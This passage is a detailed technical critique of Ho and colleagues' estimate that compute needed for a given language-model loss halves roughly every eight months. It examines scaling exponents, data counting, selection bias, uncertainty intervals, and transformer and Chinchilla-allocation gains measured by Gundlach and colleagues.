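Ho and colleagues state that their coefficients make the loss fall roughly as C^(−1/20), and they compare this with exponents of −0.048 from Kaplan and colleagues and around −0.3 from Hoffmann and colleagues. The −0.3 is not comparable because it describes the effect of increasing parameters or data alone, whereas extra compute has to be divided between the two. With an optimal split, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α+β), or 0.154 for the removable part of the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula. The coefficients in Ho and colleagues' preprint give 0.025, half of the stated 1/20. The stated value is closer to the average of α_param and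 β_data.

At a loss of 2.6 nats, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 0.09 nats on both Hoffmann and colleagues' curve and Kaplan and colleagues' curve, although the two groups used different text. With the preprint's coefficients, it lowers the loss by only 0.045 nats. If the true figure were 0.09 nats, better methods would take twice as long to match a doubling of compute at the same yearly improvement, and the halving time would be about 17 months.

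Ho and colleagues suggest that the exponents differ because most of their models fall in a range of compute where the Kaplan and Hoffmann curves have similar slopes. That would explain why their data can't distinguish between the two curves, but not why the fall they estimate is about half of what either curve implies. They also considered the missing irreducible loss, but gave it little weight because the exponents hardly changed when they put it back. However, the fitted irreducible loss in that check was close to zero, so putting it back would not be expected to change the exponents.

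Another possible cause is that the benchmarks favour narrow training text. Baevski and Auli's transformer, trained only on WikiText-103, did slightly better on that benchmark than a larger Megatron model trained on hundreds of times as much text. Comparisons like this make extra data look almost useless, which lowers the estimate of β_data.

The way Ho and colleagues count data may also affect the estimate. In their main analysis, D is the number of tokens in the training text, regardless of how many times the model trains on it. By this count, the AWD-LSTM used about a third as much compute as Zaremba's large LSTM on Penn Treebank, but it actually used about five times as much because it made many more passes through the text. The equation can't account for any contribution of those extra passes to the AWD-LSTM's lower perplexity.

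Ho and colleagues chose this definition because it is simple and because repeated passes bring diminishing returns. With other ways of counting, the preprint's median ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months. The number of passes was unknown for about 90 models, so the team had to leave them out or assume a single pass.

### The same exponents for LSTMs and transformers

The preferred equation uses the same exponents for every design. It also assumes that better methods multiply effective parameters and data by the same factor in small and large models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent networks and transformers scale differently, and tested several alternatives.

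In the preprint, giving transformers their own exponents made predictions slightly worse. On the corrected data, it reduced the error from 0.0468 to 0.0438, which is some evidence against shared exponents. The NeurIPS text still says that the preferred version outperforms the one with separate exponents.

They also tested a version in which progress comes only from gradual changes in the exponents. In the preprint, this version predicted no better than an equation without progress, so they concluded that such changes were negligible. The test may have been too weak to detect them. In the equation as printed, the exponents vary with the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponents could barely change.

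Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption of shared exponents with controlled training runs. Their LSTMs and transformers had clearly different exponents, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high target loss to 29 times at a lower one. Modern transformers and transformers without most of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponents. Sharing exponents therefore looks reasonable among transformers, but not between transformers and LSTMs. The models were small, with at most 29 million parameters.

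If the exponents do differ, some of the gain from compute will be counted as improvement over time. Most early models in the record are recurrent, most later ones are transformers, and later models also used more compute. If transformers benefit more from compute than the shared exponents imply, large recent transformers will have a lower loss than the equation predicts from their size, and the yearly terms will include the difference. Part of the apparent steady improvement would then come from using a better design at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that growing compute may explain much of what earlier work attributed to the passage of time.

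The switch to transformers can't account for the whole trend, though. On the corrected data, an equation that gives transformers separate exponents but includes no progress over time has an error of 0.0567. Adding yearly progress reduces the error to 0.0438.

### Publication date as a stand-in for method

The equation assumes that all models published on the same date used equally good methods, regardless of what researchers actually did, and that methods improved at a constant rate for eleven years. A sudden advance followed by years of stagnation would still produce a single average rate. Because there is so little data from before 2017, that average reflects the later years more than the earlier ones.

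Later models also tend to come from larger training runs, so the effects of better methods and greater scale are hard to separate. Epoch AI lists this among the study's main limitations. Separating them requires large and small models from the same year, and models of similar size from different years. The dataset has some of both, but the less model sizes overlap between years, the more the result depends on the form of the equation.

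Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the estimates can also be biased because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are, which varies between laboratories even within a year. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression will attribute part of the benefit of their methods to the data, making β_data too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too slow. If they use less data because their methods need less, the error goes the other way. Either is plausible, so the direction of the bias isn't known in advance.

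To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true growth of effective data at 45% a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. When the correlation between dataset size and method quality was 0.5, the regression gave 16.5% a year, or a doubling time of 50 months. When it was −0.5, the regression gave 93%, or 9 months. He cautions that these numbers depend on how much he assumed methods vary between laboratories.

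Whitfill also looked for signs of this bias in the actual estimates. Controlled experiments give a β_data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The growth of effective data is β_year divided by β_data, so he suggested as a "first-pass" estimate that Ho and colleagues had overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. He noted that the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

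A factor of nine is probably too high, because the two exponents describe different quantities. The experimental exponent applies only to loss above the irreducible part, while Ho and colleagues' applies to the whole loss. If the loss is 3.0 nats and the irreducible part is 1.8, the remainder is 40% of the total, so an exponent of 0.37 would appear as about 0.15 in an equation without E. The yearly term would shrink in the same proportion, so its ratio to the exponent would not change. This difference in what the exponents measure explains a good part of the gap, but 0.15 is still nearly four times 0.04. Selection of the kind Whitfill describes, narrow training text, or uncounted repeated passes could explain the rest.

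## The eight-month estimate and its uncertainty

Ho and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2024 and published a corrected version at NeurIPS later that year. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months in the preprint and a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months in the conference version.

Most of the difference between the two abstracts comes from which interval each one reports, rather than from the corrections. The preprint's abstract uses the preferred equation alone, while the conference abstract uses the pooled results of 13 versions of the equation.

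### The two sets of results

The last column converts each interval into the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed loss falls in a year. A halving time of T months gives a factor of 2^(12/T).

| Result | Median (months) | Interval (months) | Yearly factor, slow end to fast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Preprint, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 1.6 to 256 |
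| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 2.1 to 12 |
| The same | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 (95%) | 1.8 to 32 |
| NeurIPS, 13 versions pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 1.45 to 133 |
| The same | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 (95%) | 1.40 to 10,000 |

The main text of the conference paper calls 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval. This is probably a slip, because the abstract and an appendix treat it as a 90% interval, and a footnote gives 0.9 to 24.6 months as the 95% interval.

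Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. They reviewed the data again and fixed errors, which they don't describe, and they changed how they pooled results. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of equation and penalty strength that predicted best, so one equation could appear several times with slightly different penalties. The conference paper uses each equation once, with its best penalty. This better represents the uncertainty about which equation is right.

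For the preferred equation, the median fell by more than two months, to about six months. The fast end of the 95% interval fell by about the same amount, while the slow end rose slightly, from 14.3 to 14.8 months. The "eight months" in the conference abstract is the pooled median of 7.5 months, rounded up.

Anson Ho, the first author, restated the result in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 as a threefold saving per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times, or halving times of about 2 to 20 months. He said that this interval came from updated data, and that Whitfill had found a bug in the original code, which didn't change the numbers very much.

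### Why the fast end is so extreme

With a halving time of 1.7 months, matching a training run that used 10^24 FLOP one January would take less than 10^22 FLOP the next. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of such fast rates and report them for transparency.

These rates appear because the calculation divides by small, uncertain exponents. In the conference version, nearly all the measured progress is growth in effective data, whose rate is β_year/β_data, or 0.038/0.030. Changing only β_data, from the bottom of its 90% interval (0.020) to the top (0.050), raises the halving time from 4.4 months to 11. In a resampled dataset where extra training text appears almost useless, β_data is close to zero, and even a slight yearly improvement seems equivalent to an enormous increase in data.

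The slow end of the interval is therefore more informative than the fast end. But resampling only shows how much the result depends on which models are in the dataset. An error that affects most models in the same direction, such as a general move to more favourable tokenizers, would shift the whole interval without widening it.

The corrected data also made the result more sensitive to other choices. The table gives medians in months, with intervals in brackets. The preprint's intervals are all 95%, and the conference paper's are 90% for the first three rows and 95% for the rest.

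| Analysis | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| All models, with correlated errors within a paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Counting every pass through the text | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
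| Repeated passes count for less | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

In the preprint, four of the six alternatives gave medians between 8 and 9.2 months. In the conference version, all six medians are shorter than the main result, and one fell from 9.1 months to 1.7. The interval for that 1.7-month estimate includes negative halving times, which would mean that methods got worse and needed more compute to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues accept that this analysis shows no statistically significant progress. They suspect the cause is its assumption of a single pass over the training data, since some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes, and they doubt that all those passes should count equally. That is a good reason to distrust this analysis, but the others also show that reasonable changes in method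 can move the median by a few months.

### Comparing individual models

Ho and colleagues checked the estimate directly, without using the regression equation. They compared a well-known model with later ones of about the same loss, plotting the models' training compute against publication date and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line gives the halving time.

| Reference model | Range of loss counted as a match (nats) | Preprint (months) | NeurIPS version (months) |
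|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 | not included |
| Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 | not included |
| ALiBi, a transformer with a new way of encoding word positions | not comparable | not included | 16.6 |

In the preprint, changing only the reference model changes the result by up to a factor of 2.5. Ho and colleagues cite this variation and the small number of matching models as reasons not to rely on the check. Each of the conference paper's charts labels only six or seven models.

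The choice of Megatron-LM shows how the estimate can go wrong. The range of losses fits the 355-million-parameter Megatron model, which has a loss of 2.96 nats. Baevski and Auli's transformer had already beaten that loss with far less compute because it was trained on a narrow set of text. If later models that match Megatron-LM also trained on the benchmark's own text, part of their compute saving comes from that choice of text.

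Gopher's range is nearly half a nat wide, from 2.32 down to 1.87, so the models in it don't perform equally well. On the published Chinchilla curve, which describes loss on different text, going from the top of that range to the bottom takes more than 3,000 times as much compute, compared with about twice as much for GPT-2's range.

The conference paper dropped GPT-2 and Gopher, which had given the fastest rates, without explaining why. It describes the remaining results of 11.7 and 16.6 months as consistent with the pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. But both are longer than 11.3 months, the upper end of the preferred equation's 90% interval. With so few models, this is weak evidence that the regression overestimates the rate of progress, but it doesn't confirm a halving time of six months.

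### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the trend to estimate that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 7.5 months, it halves 14.4 times in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

They started from 2014 because their earliest model with known training compute dates from that year. Later writers often apply the 22,000-fold figure to the whole period of the dataset, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they quoted it for 2012 to 2023. Over those eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain would mean a halving time of about nine months, whereas a halving time of 7.5 months would produce a gain of about 200,000-fold.

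Compounding over nine years greatly magnifies the uncertainty:

| Halving time (months) | Where it comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Slow end of the pooled 90% interval | 28 |
| 11.3 | Slow end of the preferred equation's 90% interval | 750 |
| 8.4 | Preprint's preferred equation | 7,400 |
| 7.5 | Pooled median | 22,000 |
| 6.1 | NeurIPS version's preferred equation | 210,000 |
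| 3.3 | Fast end of the preferred equation's 90% interval | 7 billion |

Ho and colleagues warn that they found no gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000 times, in their data. They point out that such a gain would be hard to observe, since early researchers didn't use much compute. Zaremba's large LSTM from 2014 took about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to train. One 22,000th of that is about 10^12 FLOP, which is enough to train a network of about 160,000 parameters for a single pass through Penn Treebank. That is 16 parameters for each word in the vocabulary, with none left for the rest of the network. Modern methods are very unlikely to make so small a network match the LSTM's perplexity of 78.4.

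The extrapolation also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues say that some innovations probably stop helping as models grow, while others help only large models. They therefore say that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models match much larger ones. The 22,000-fold figure is best understood as the yearly rate restated over nine years, with no separate evidence behind it. (Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reconstruct a total of this size from individual innovations.)

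Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. This method from game theory averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. They attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. In the conference version, the algorithmic share is about 44% between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, 24% between the 2012 network and GPT-3, and 5% between Baevski and Auli's transformer and GPT-2. These shares come from single best estimates, and Ho and colleagues describe them as illustrative. The shares also depend on which models are compared. GPT-2 was much larger than Baevski and Auli's transformer and came out only months later, so algorithms had little time to improve.

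### Why compute and publication date are hard to separate

Training runs grew while methods improved, and a simplified example shows how much this affects the estimate.

Suppose that every model lies exactly on a trend in which training compute doubles twice a year and loss falls by 0.16 nats a year. To find the contribution of better methods, somebody has to subtract the contribution of compute, which depends on how much one doubling lowers the loss:

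| Fall in loss per doubling of compute (nats) | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall left for better methods | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 4.7 months |
| 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 7.7 months |
| 0.060 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 18 months |
| 0.080 | 0.16 | 0 | no progress |

All four rows fit the data equally well. A higher value for a doubling lengthens the halving time in two ways, because it leaves less improvement for methods to explain and makes that improvement equivalent to fewer doublings.

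Only models that depart from the trend provide evidence about which row is right. The dataset includes some, so the regression can produce an estimate, but it depends heavily on those models. If they are also unusual in other ways, such as their training text, the estimate can be biased.

### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

Whitfill objects that the quality of a laboratory's methods may be related to how much data it uses, even among models from the same year.

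To calculate the bias, Whitfill considered only the data term of the equation, with no irreducible loss, and added a term for each laboratory's methods:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year t − βε

L is the loss, D the size of the training text and t the date. The new quantity, ε, measures how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. If ε is 0.69, the laboratory gets as much from each token as an average laboratory gets from two. Ho and colleagues' equation leaves out ε, so the other terms absorb its effect.

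Let g be the true yearly growth rate of effective data, which is β_year/β. Whitfill's formula for the bias simplifies to:

estimated g = (g − s × k) / (1 + k)

Here s is the yearly growth rate of the training sets, and k is how much ε rises per unit of ln D among models from the same date. A positive k, meaning that laboratories with more data also have better methods, makes the estimate too slow, and a negative k makes it too fast. The formula requires k to be above −1. Growth in training sets makes the bias worse, because any error in the value of data is multiplied by that growth.

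Whitfill's simulations, in which a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, fit this formula if s is about 0.95 and k is about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other. With that s, the formula can also show what the true rate would be if the preprint's estimate of g, 0.90 a year, were biased:

| Value of each token to a model with ten times as much text as others from the same date | k | True doubling time of effective data |
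|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 0.30 | 5.7 months |
| The same | 0 | 9.2 months |
| Half as much | −0.30 | 24 months |
| A third as much | −0.48 | 39 years |

The estimate is therefore very sensitive to hard-to-notice differences between laboratories. The formula also implies that selection can't explain the whole gap between the experimental β of 0.37 and Ho and colleagues' 0.04. That would require a k of about −0.89, which, given how fast training sets grew, would mean that methods became much worse every year. Whitfill's "first-pass" factor of nine corrects β but leaves β_year unchanged, although his formula implies both are biased.

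Whitfill gives reasons for a bias in either direction. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best researchers, which would make k positive. But if Anthropic, for example, had much better algorithms than xAI, it could release the leading model with a modest amount of data and have little reason to collect more, which would make k negative.

Differences in training text are another reason to expect a negative k in this dataset. The regression counts anything that makes a token more useful for the test as part of ε, including how closely the training text resembles the test text. Models with small training sets, such as Baevski and Auli's, often trained on the benchmark's own training text, while the largest models trained on general web text, so the regression may undervalue data and overstate progress. Ho and colleagues got 5.7 months when they used only models that had trained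 on the benchmark's training text, but this check doesn't rule out the bias, because a web-scale model such as Megatron-LM also qualifies if its data included the benchmark's Wikipedia articles.

In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He agreed that laboratories clearly do not all have equally good software at any given time. He still thought there was a decent case that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, because different approaches give similar rates and individual comparisons are consistent with them. In one comparison, OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same training compute. From this he derived an improvement by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

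Comparisons like that are useful because they don't require a regression, but they also include gains that wouldn't appear in the loss on WikiText. The agreement between approaches is less reassuring because most of them also use published models. Whitfill notes that selection bias affects almost all estimates of this type. He suggests running controlled experiments instead, or finding something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting their methods. A delay in chip deliveries might be an example.

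### Which conclusions hold across the interval

Every interval for the main result, including the pooled ones, implies that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell over time. At the slow end of the pooled 90% interval, it fell by about 31% a year, a 28-fold reduction over nine years. A specific rate, such as threefold a year, is much harder to defend.

Ho and colleagues also conclude that algorithms improved faster than hardware, based on a comparison with Moore's law, which they take as a doubling every two years. The 95% interval for their preferred equation ends at 14.8 months, well under two years. The pooled 90% interval ends at 22.5 months, only just under, and the pooled 95% interval ends at 24.6 months, slightly over. Selection bias could also overturn the conclusion. If a model trained on ten times as much text as others from the same date got half as much from each token,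 the preprint's estimate would correspond to a true rate about equal to Moore's law.

The claim that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms is less secure. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the physical compute used for training doubled roughly every six months. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 7.5 months, the pooled median, then compute grew faster. If it doubled every 6.1 months, the preferred equation's estimate, then the two grew at almost the same rate, and that estimate's interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months allows either to have been faster. Ho and colleagues also compare a millionfold growth in compute with the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain, but this slightly overstates compute's lead, because a millionfold increase takes ten years at a six-month doubling time, not nine. The Shapley values support the claim more strongly, but they compare a few landmark models,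 which grew unusually fast.

The central estimate of 8 months does agree with others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it beside a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of open models. Those rates correspond to halving times of 6 and 7½ months. But Ho and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, so their result would also have been consistent with estimates of 1.5-fold or 50-fold a year. The close match therefore adds little confidence in the exact rate.

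## The transformer and other gains that grow with compute

The transformer was the biggest change in method in the period that Ho and colleagues studied. In controlled experiments, the share of compute it saved over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, although their main equation assumes that such savings don't depend on scale. Dividing compute better between parameters and training text also saves a larger share as compute grows.

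### What the transformer changed

An LSTM has to process text in order. It needs its state after the 999th token to process the 1,000th, so training on a 1,024-token passage takes 1,024 sequential steps, however many processors are used. A transformer computes every position at the same time during training because the whole passage is already available, and a mask hides later tokens from each position. Only the layers have to run in sequence, and the largest GPT-2 model has 48.

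The transformer also uses earlier text more directly than an LSTM does. At each position, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the position's query with the keys of all the earlier positions, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of their values. If a name appeared 400 tokens ago, the layer can use it by giving that position a high weight. An LSTM can use the name only if its fixed-size state still holds it after 400 updates.

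These comparisons require extra operations, but relatively few in a large model. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, they add a fraction of about n/(12d) to the usual compute, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token). The fraction is 5% with 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, as in the largest GPT-2, but 67% with the same number of tokens and a width of 128.

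Parallel processing saves time but not arithmetic, since an LSTM also uses each of its parameters about once per token. It therefore doesn't count as algorithmic progress in the sense of saved operations. It mainly let developers use far more chips on one model, which appears in the historical record as growth in compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a compute-equivalent gain may understate the transformer's importance for this reason.

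### The first comparisons

The transformer began as a translation system. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reports a score of 41.0 on English-to-French translation for the larger version, better than any earlier single model, at less than a quarter of the previous best system's training cost. (The score, BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.)

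Hernandez and Brown later calculated how much compute the transformer needed to match older translation systems. It needed 61 times less than Seq2Seq, a pair of LSTMs from 2014, and 9 times less than GNMT, Google's recurrent system from the year before the transformer. The 61-fold saving includes three years of other progress in translation, so the comparison with GNMT is a better measure of the transformer's own contribution. Neither figure measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Some writers credit the 61-fold figure, rounded to 60, to Ho and colleagues, who only quoted it.

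Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, with the same 1,024-token context, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters outside the embedding table. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did but couldn't match them on later tokens, as one would expect if the transformer's main advantage is its access to distant text. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the length of the test passages. They compared losses at a given model size, not the compute needed to reach a given loss, so their result doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

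### Ho and colleagues' estimate

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from their historical dataset by adding one coefficient, γ, to their equation. The equation multiplies a transformer's predicted loss by 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), a factor between 0 and 1, and leaves the loss unchanged for other designs, mostly recurrent networks. The fitted γ was about 3, so a transformer's predicted loss is about 5% lower than that of another design with the same number of parameters, amount of training text and publication date. They then calculated how much they could reduce the transformer's parameters and training text before it lost that advantage.

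The preprint's headline estimate is a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. In the NeurIPS version the estimate is 9.6, although the summary of findings still gives the preprint's range of 3 to 46. Intervals below are 95% for the preprint and 90% for the NeurIPS version.

| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 4.6% (3.0 to 7.0) | 5.4% (3.8 to 6.9) |
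| Gain at 10^22 FLOP | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4 (4.2 to 19.5) |
| Gain at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |

On their reckoning, the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

A 4.6% reduction in loss equates to such a large compute gain because extra compute lowers the loss slowly in their equation. With the preprint's main coefficients, doubling compute lowers the loss by 1.7%, so a 4.6% reduction is equivalent to 2.7 doublings, or 6.6 times the compute. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, where doubling compute lowers the loss by twice as much, the same reduction would be equivalent to only 2.6 times the compute. The upper end of the interval is high for the same reason.

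The coefficient also includes the effect of anything else that distinguishes transformers from recurrent networks in the dataset. Subword tokens, for example, became common at around the same time and can lower perplexity by about 30% by themselves. At a loss of 3 nats, a 4.6% reduction in loss lowers perplexity by only 13%, so a minority of transformers with favourable tokenizers could account for much of the effect. Ho and colleagues didn't control for context length either. When they tried to measure progress among non-transformers alone, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −31 to 35 months, which is too wide to be useful.

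The equation assumes that using a transformer reduces loss by the same percentage at every scale. The resulting gain is slightly larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^22, but the equation could not have shown an advantage that grows steeply with compute.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problems of historical data by training their own models. They used one dataset (C4, a filtered collection of web pages), one tokenizer, one validation set of 500,000 tokens, and passages of 128 tokens.

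They began with ablations. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that all the altered models could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
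| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | less than 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range, and a position encoding gives the attention layers each token's position in the sequence. The activation function is the non-linear step within a layer. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting parameters, and the schedule sets the size of the adjustments over the course of training.

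Each of these changes saves less than half the compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing a new component usually reported larger gains than later papers that used it only for comparison.

Multiplying the individual gains together also overstates the total. The team built a "Retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 original, by reversing four of the improvements at once. Multiplication predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team's explanation is that a model's components are suited to each other. A modern model with one old component may perform worse than the old model did, so reversing improvements one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

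The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which makes the shortfall among transformers much smaller and the one for the LSTM larger. By either measure, the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer saved less than a factor of ten in compute at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then took estimates from the literature for three improvements they hadn't tested: 2 times for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better tokenizers. Multiplying these together with 7.9 gives about 76, far below Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

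### Why the gain rises from 8 to 29

To find out whether the gain depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, on 40 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the transformer runs took between about 6 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP. For each design, they tested eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and used the results to set the rate for every model. They then fitted this curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute:

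L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss of their text.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, which is why the team treats the improvements since 2017 as saving about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM has a clearly lower exponent, so each increase in compute helps it less. On these curves, an LSTM would outperform a modern transformer below about 10^13 FLOP and fall further behind as compute increases above that.

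Solving for compute gives C = (A/(L − 1.9))^(1/α), where the exponent 1/α is 14.9 for the LSTM and 10.8 for the modern transformer. Lowering the target loss from 5.3 nats to 4.4 cuts the removable loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. The LSTM then needs 1.36^14.9, or 98 times, as much compute, and the transformer needs 1.36^10.8, or 27 times, as much. The transformer's gain over the LSTM must therefore be 98/27, or 3.6, times as large at the lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 times at 5.3 nats and 29 times at 4.4.

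| Target loss (nats) | Compute for modern transformer | Compute for LSTM | Gain from the rounded fits | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7 | 7.9 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 | 29 |
| 3.4 | 8 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | about 200 | not reported |

The rounded exponents give slightly lower gains than the published ones, but the same growth. The largest LSTM used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the LSTM's compute at 4.4 nats already appears to be an extrapolation. Both designs are far outside the range of the experiments in the last row.

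Other research partly supports the idea. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol (2021), which also found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. But they also cite a study of translation models that found little difference in how ordinary transformers and LSTM-transformer hybrids benefit from more data.

### The gain from Chinchilla's allocation

The second gain that grows with compute came from a better balance between model size and training text, and required no new design. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow about equally. The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much compute the earlier advice wasted.

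Gundlach and colleagues convert Kaplan and colleagues' advice into these rules:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

They take the published Chinchilla formula as the truth, use it to predict the loss from this split, and then ask how much compute an optimal split would need for the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a frontier training budget in 2023, the calculation looks like this:

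| Split | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty (nats) | Data penalty (nats) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Optimal | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |
| Optimal, same loss as Kaplan | 3.5 × 10^21 | 3.2 billion | 180 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 | 2.22 |

The gain is 1.3 × 10^22 divided by 3.5 × 10^21, or 3.7. The Kaplan model is so large that its size hardly limits it, but it was trained on less than one token per parameter, and nearly all of its removable loss comes from training on too little text.

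The optimal split's gain over the Kaplan rule increases with compute because the Kaplan rule adds text so slowly. Under that rule, the data penalty shrinks only as C^(−0.076), while the removable loss under an optimal split shrinks as C^(−0.154). By the same formulas, the two splits are almost equally good at 10^19 FLOP, but the optimal split has a gain of about 1.9 at 10^21 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

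Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation and got a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's scale and 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They point out that GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on only 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, so developers were working roughly as Kaplan and colleagues had advised.

Developers did not follow the Kaplan rules exactly, which matters at large scale. For GPT-3's compute of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the rules call for about 100 billion training tokens, and switching from that split to the optimal one would give a gain of about 11 times. But GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and putting its real size and token count into the Chinchilla formula gives a gain of only about 3 times. The lower figure is the relevant one for measuring historical progress because it describes a model that somebody trained. Both figures depend on the published Chinchilla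 constants, which fit the original data poorly.

### The 3,360-fold total

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and divided the total gain since 2012 into three parts:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's allocation
- 3.7 times from changing to Chinchilla's allocation
- 2.6 times from improvements that they treat as independent of scale

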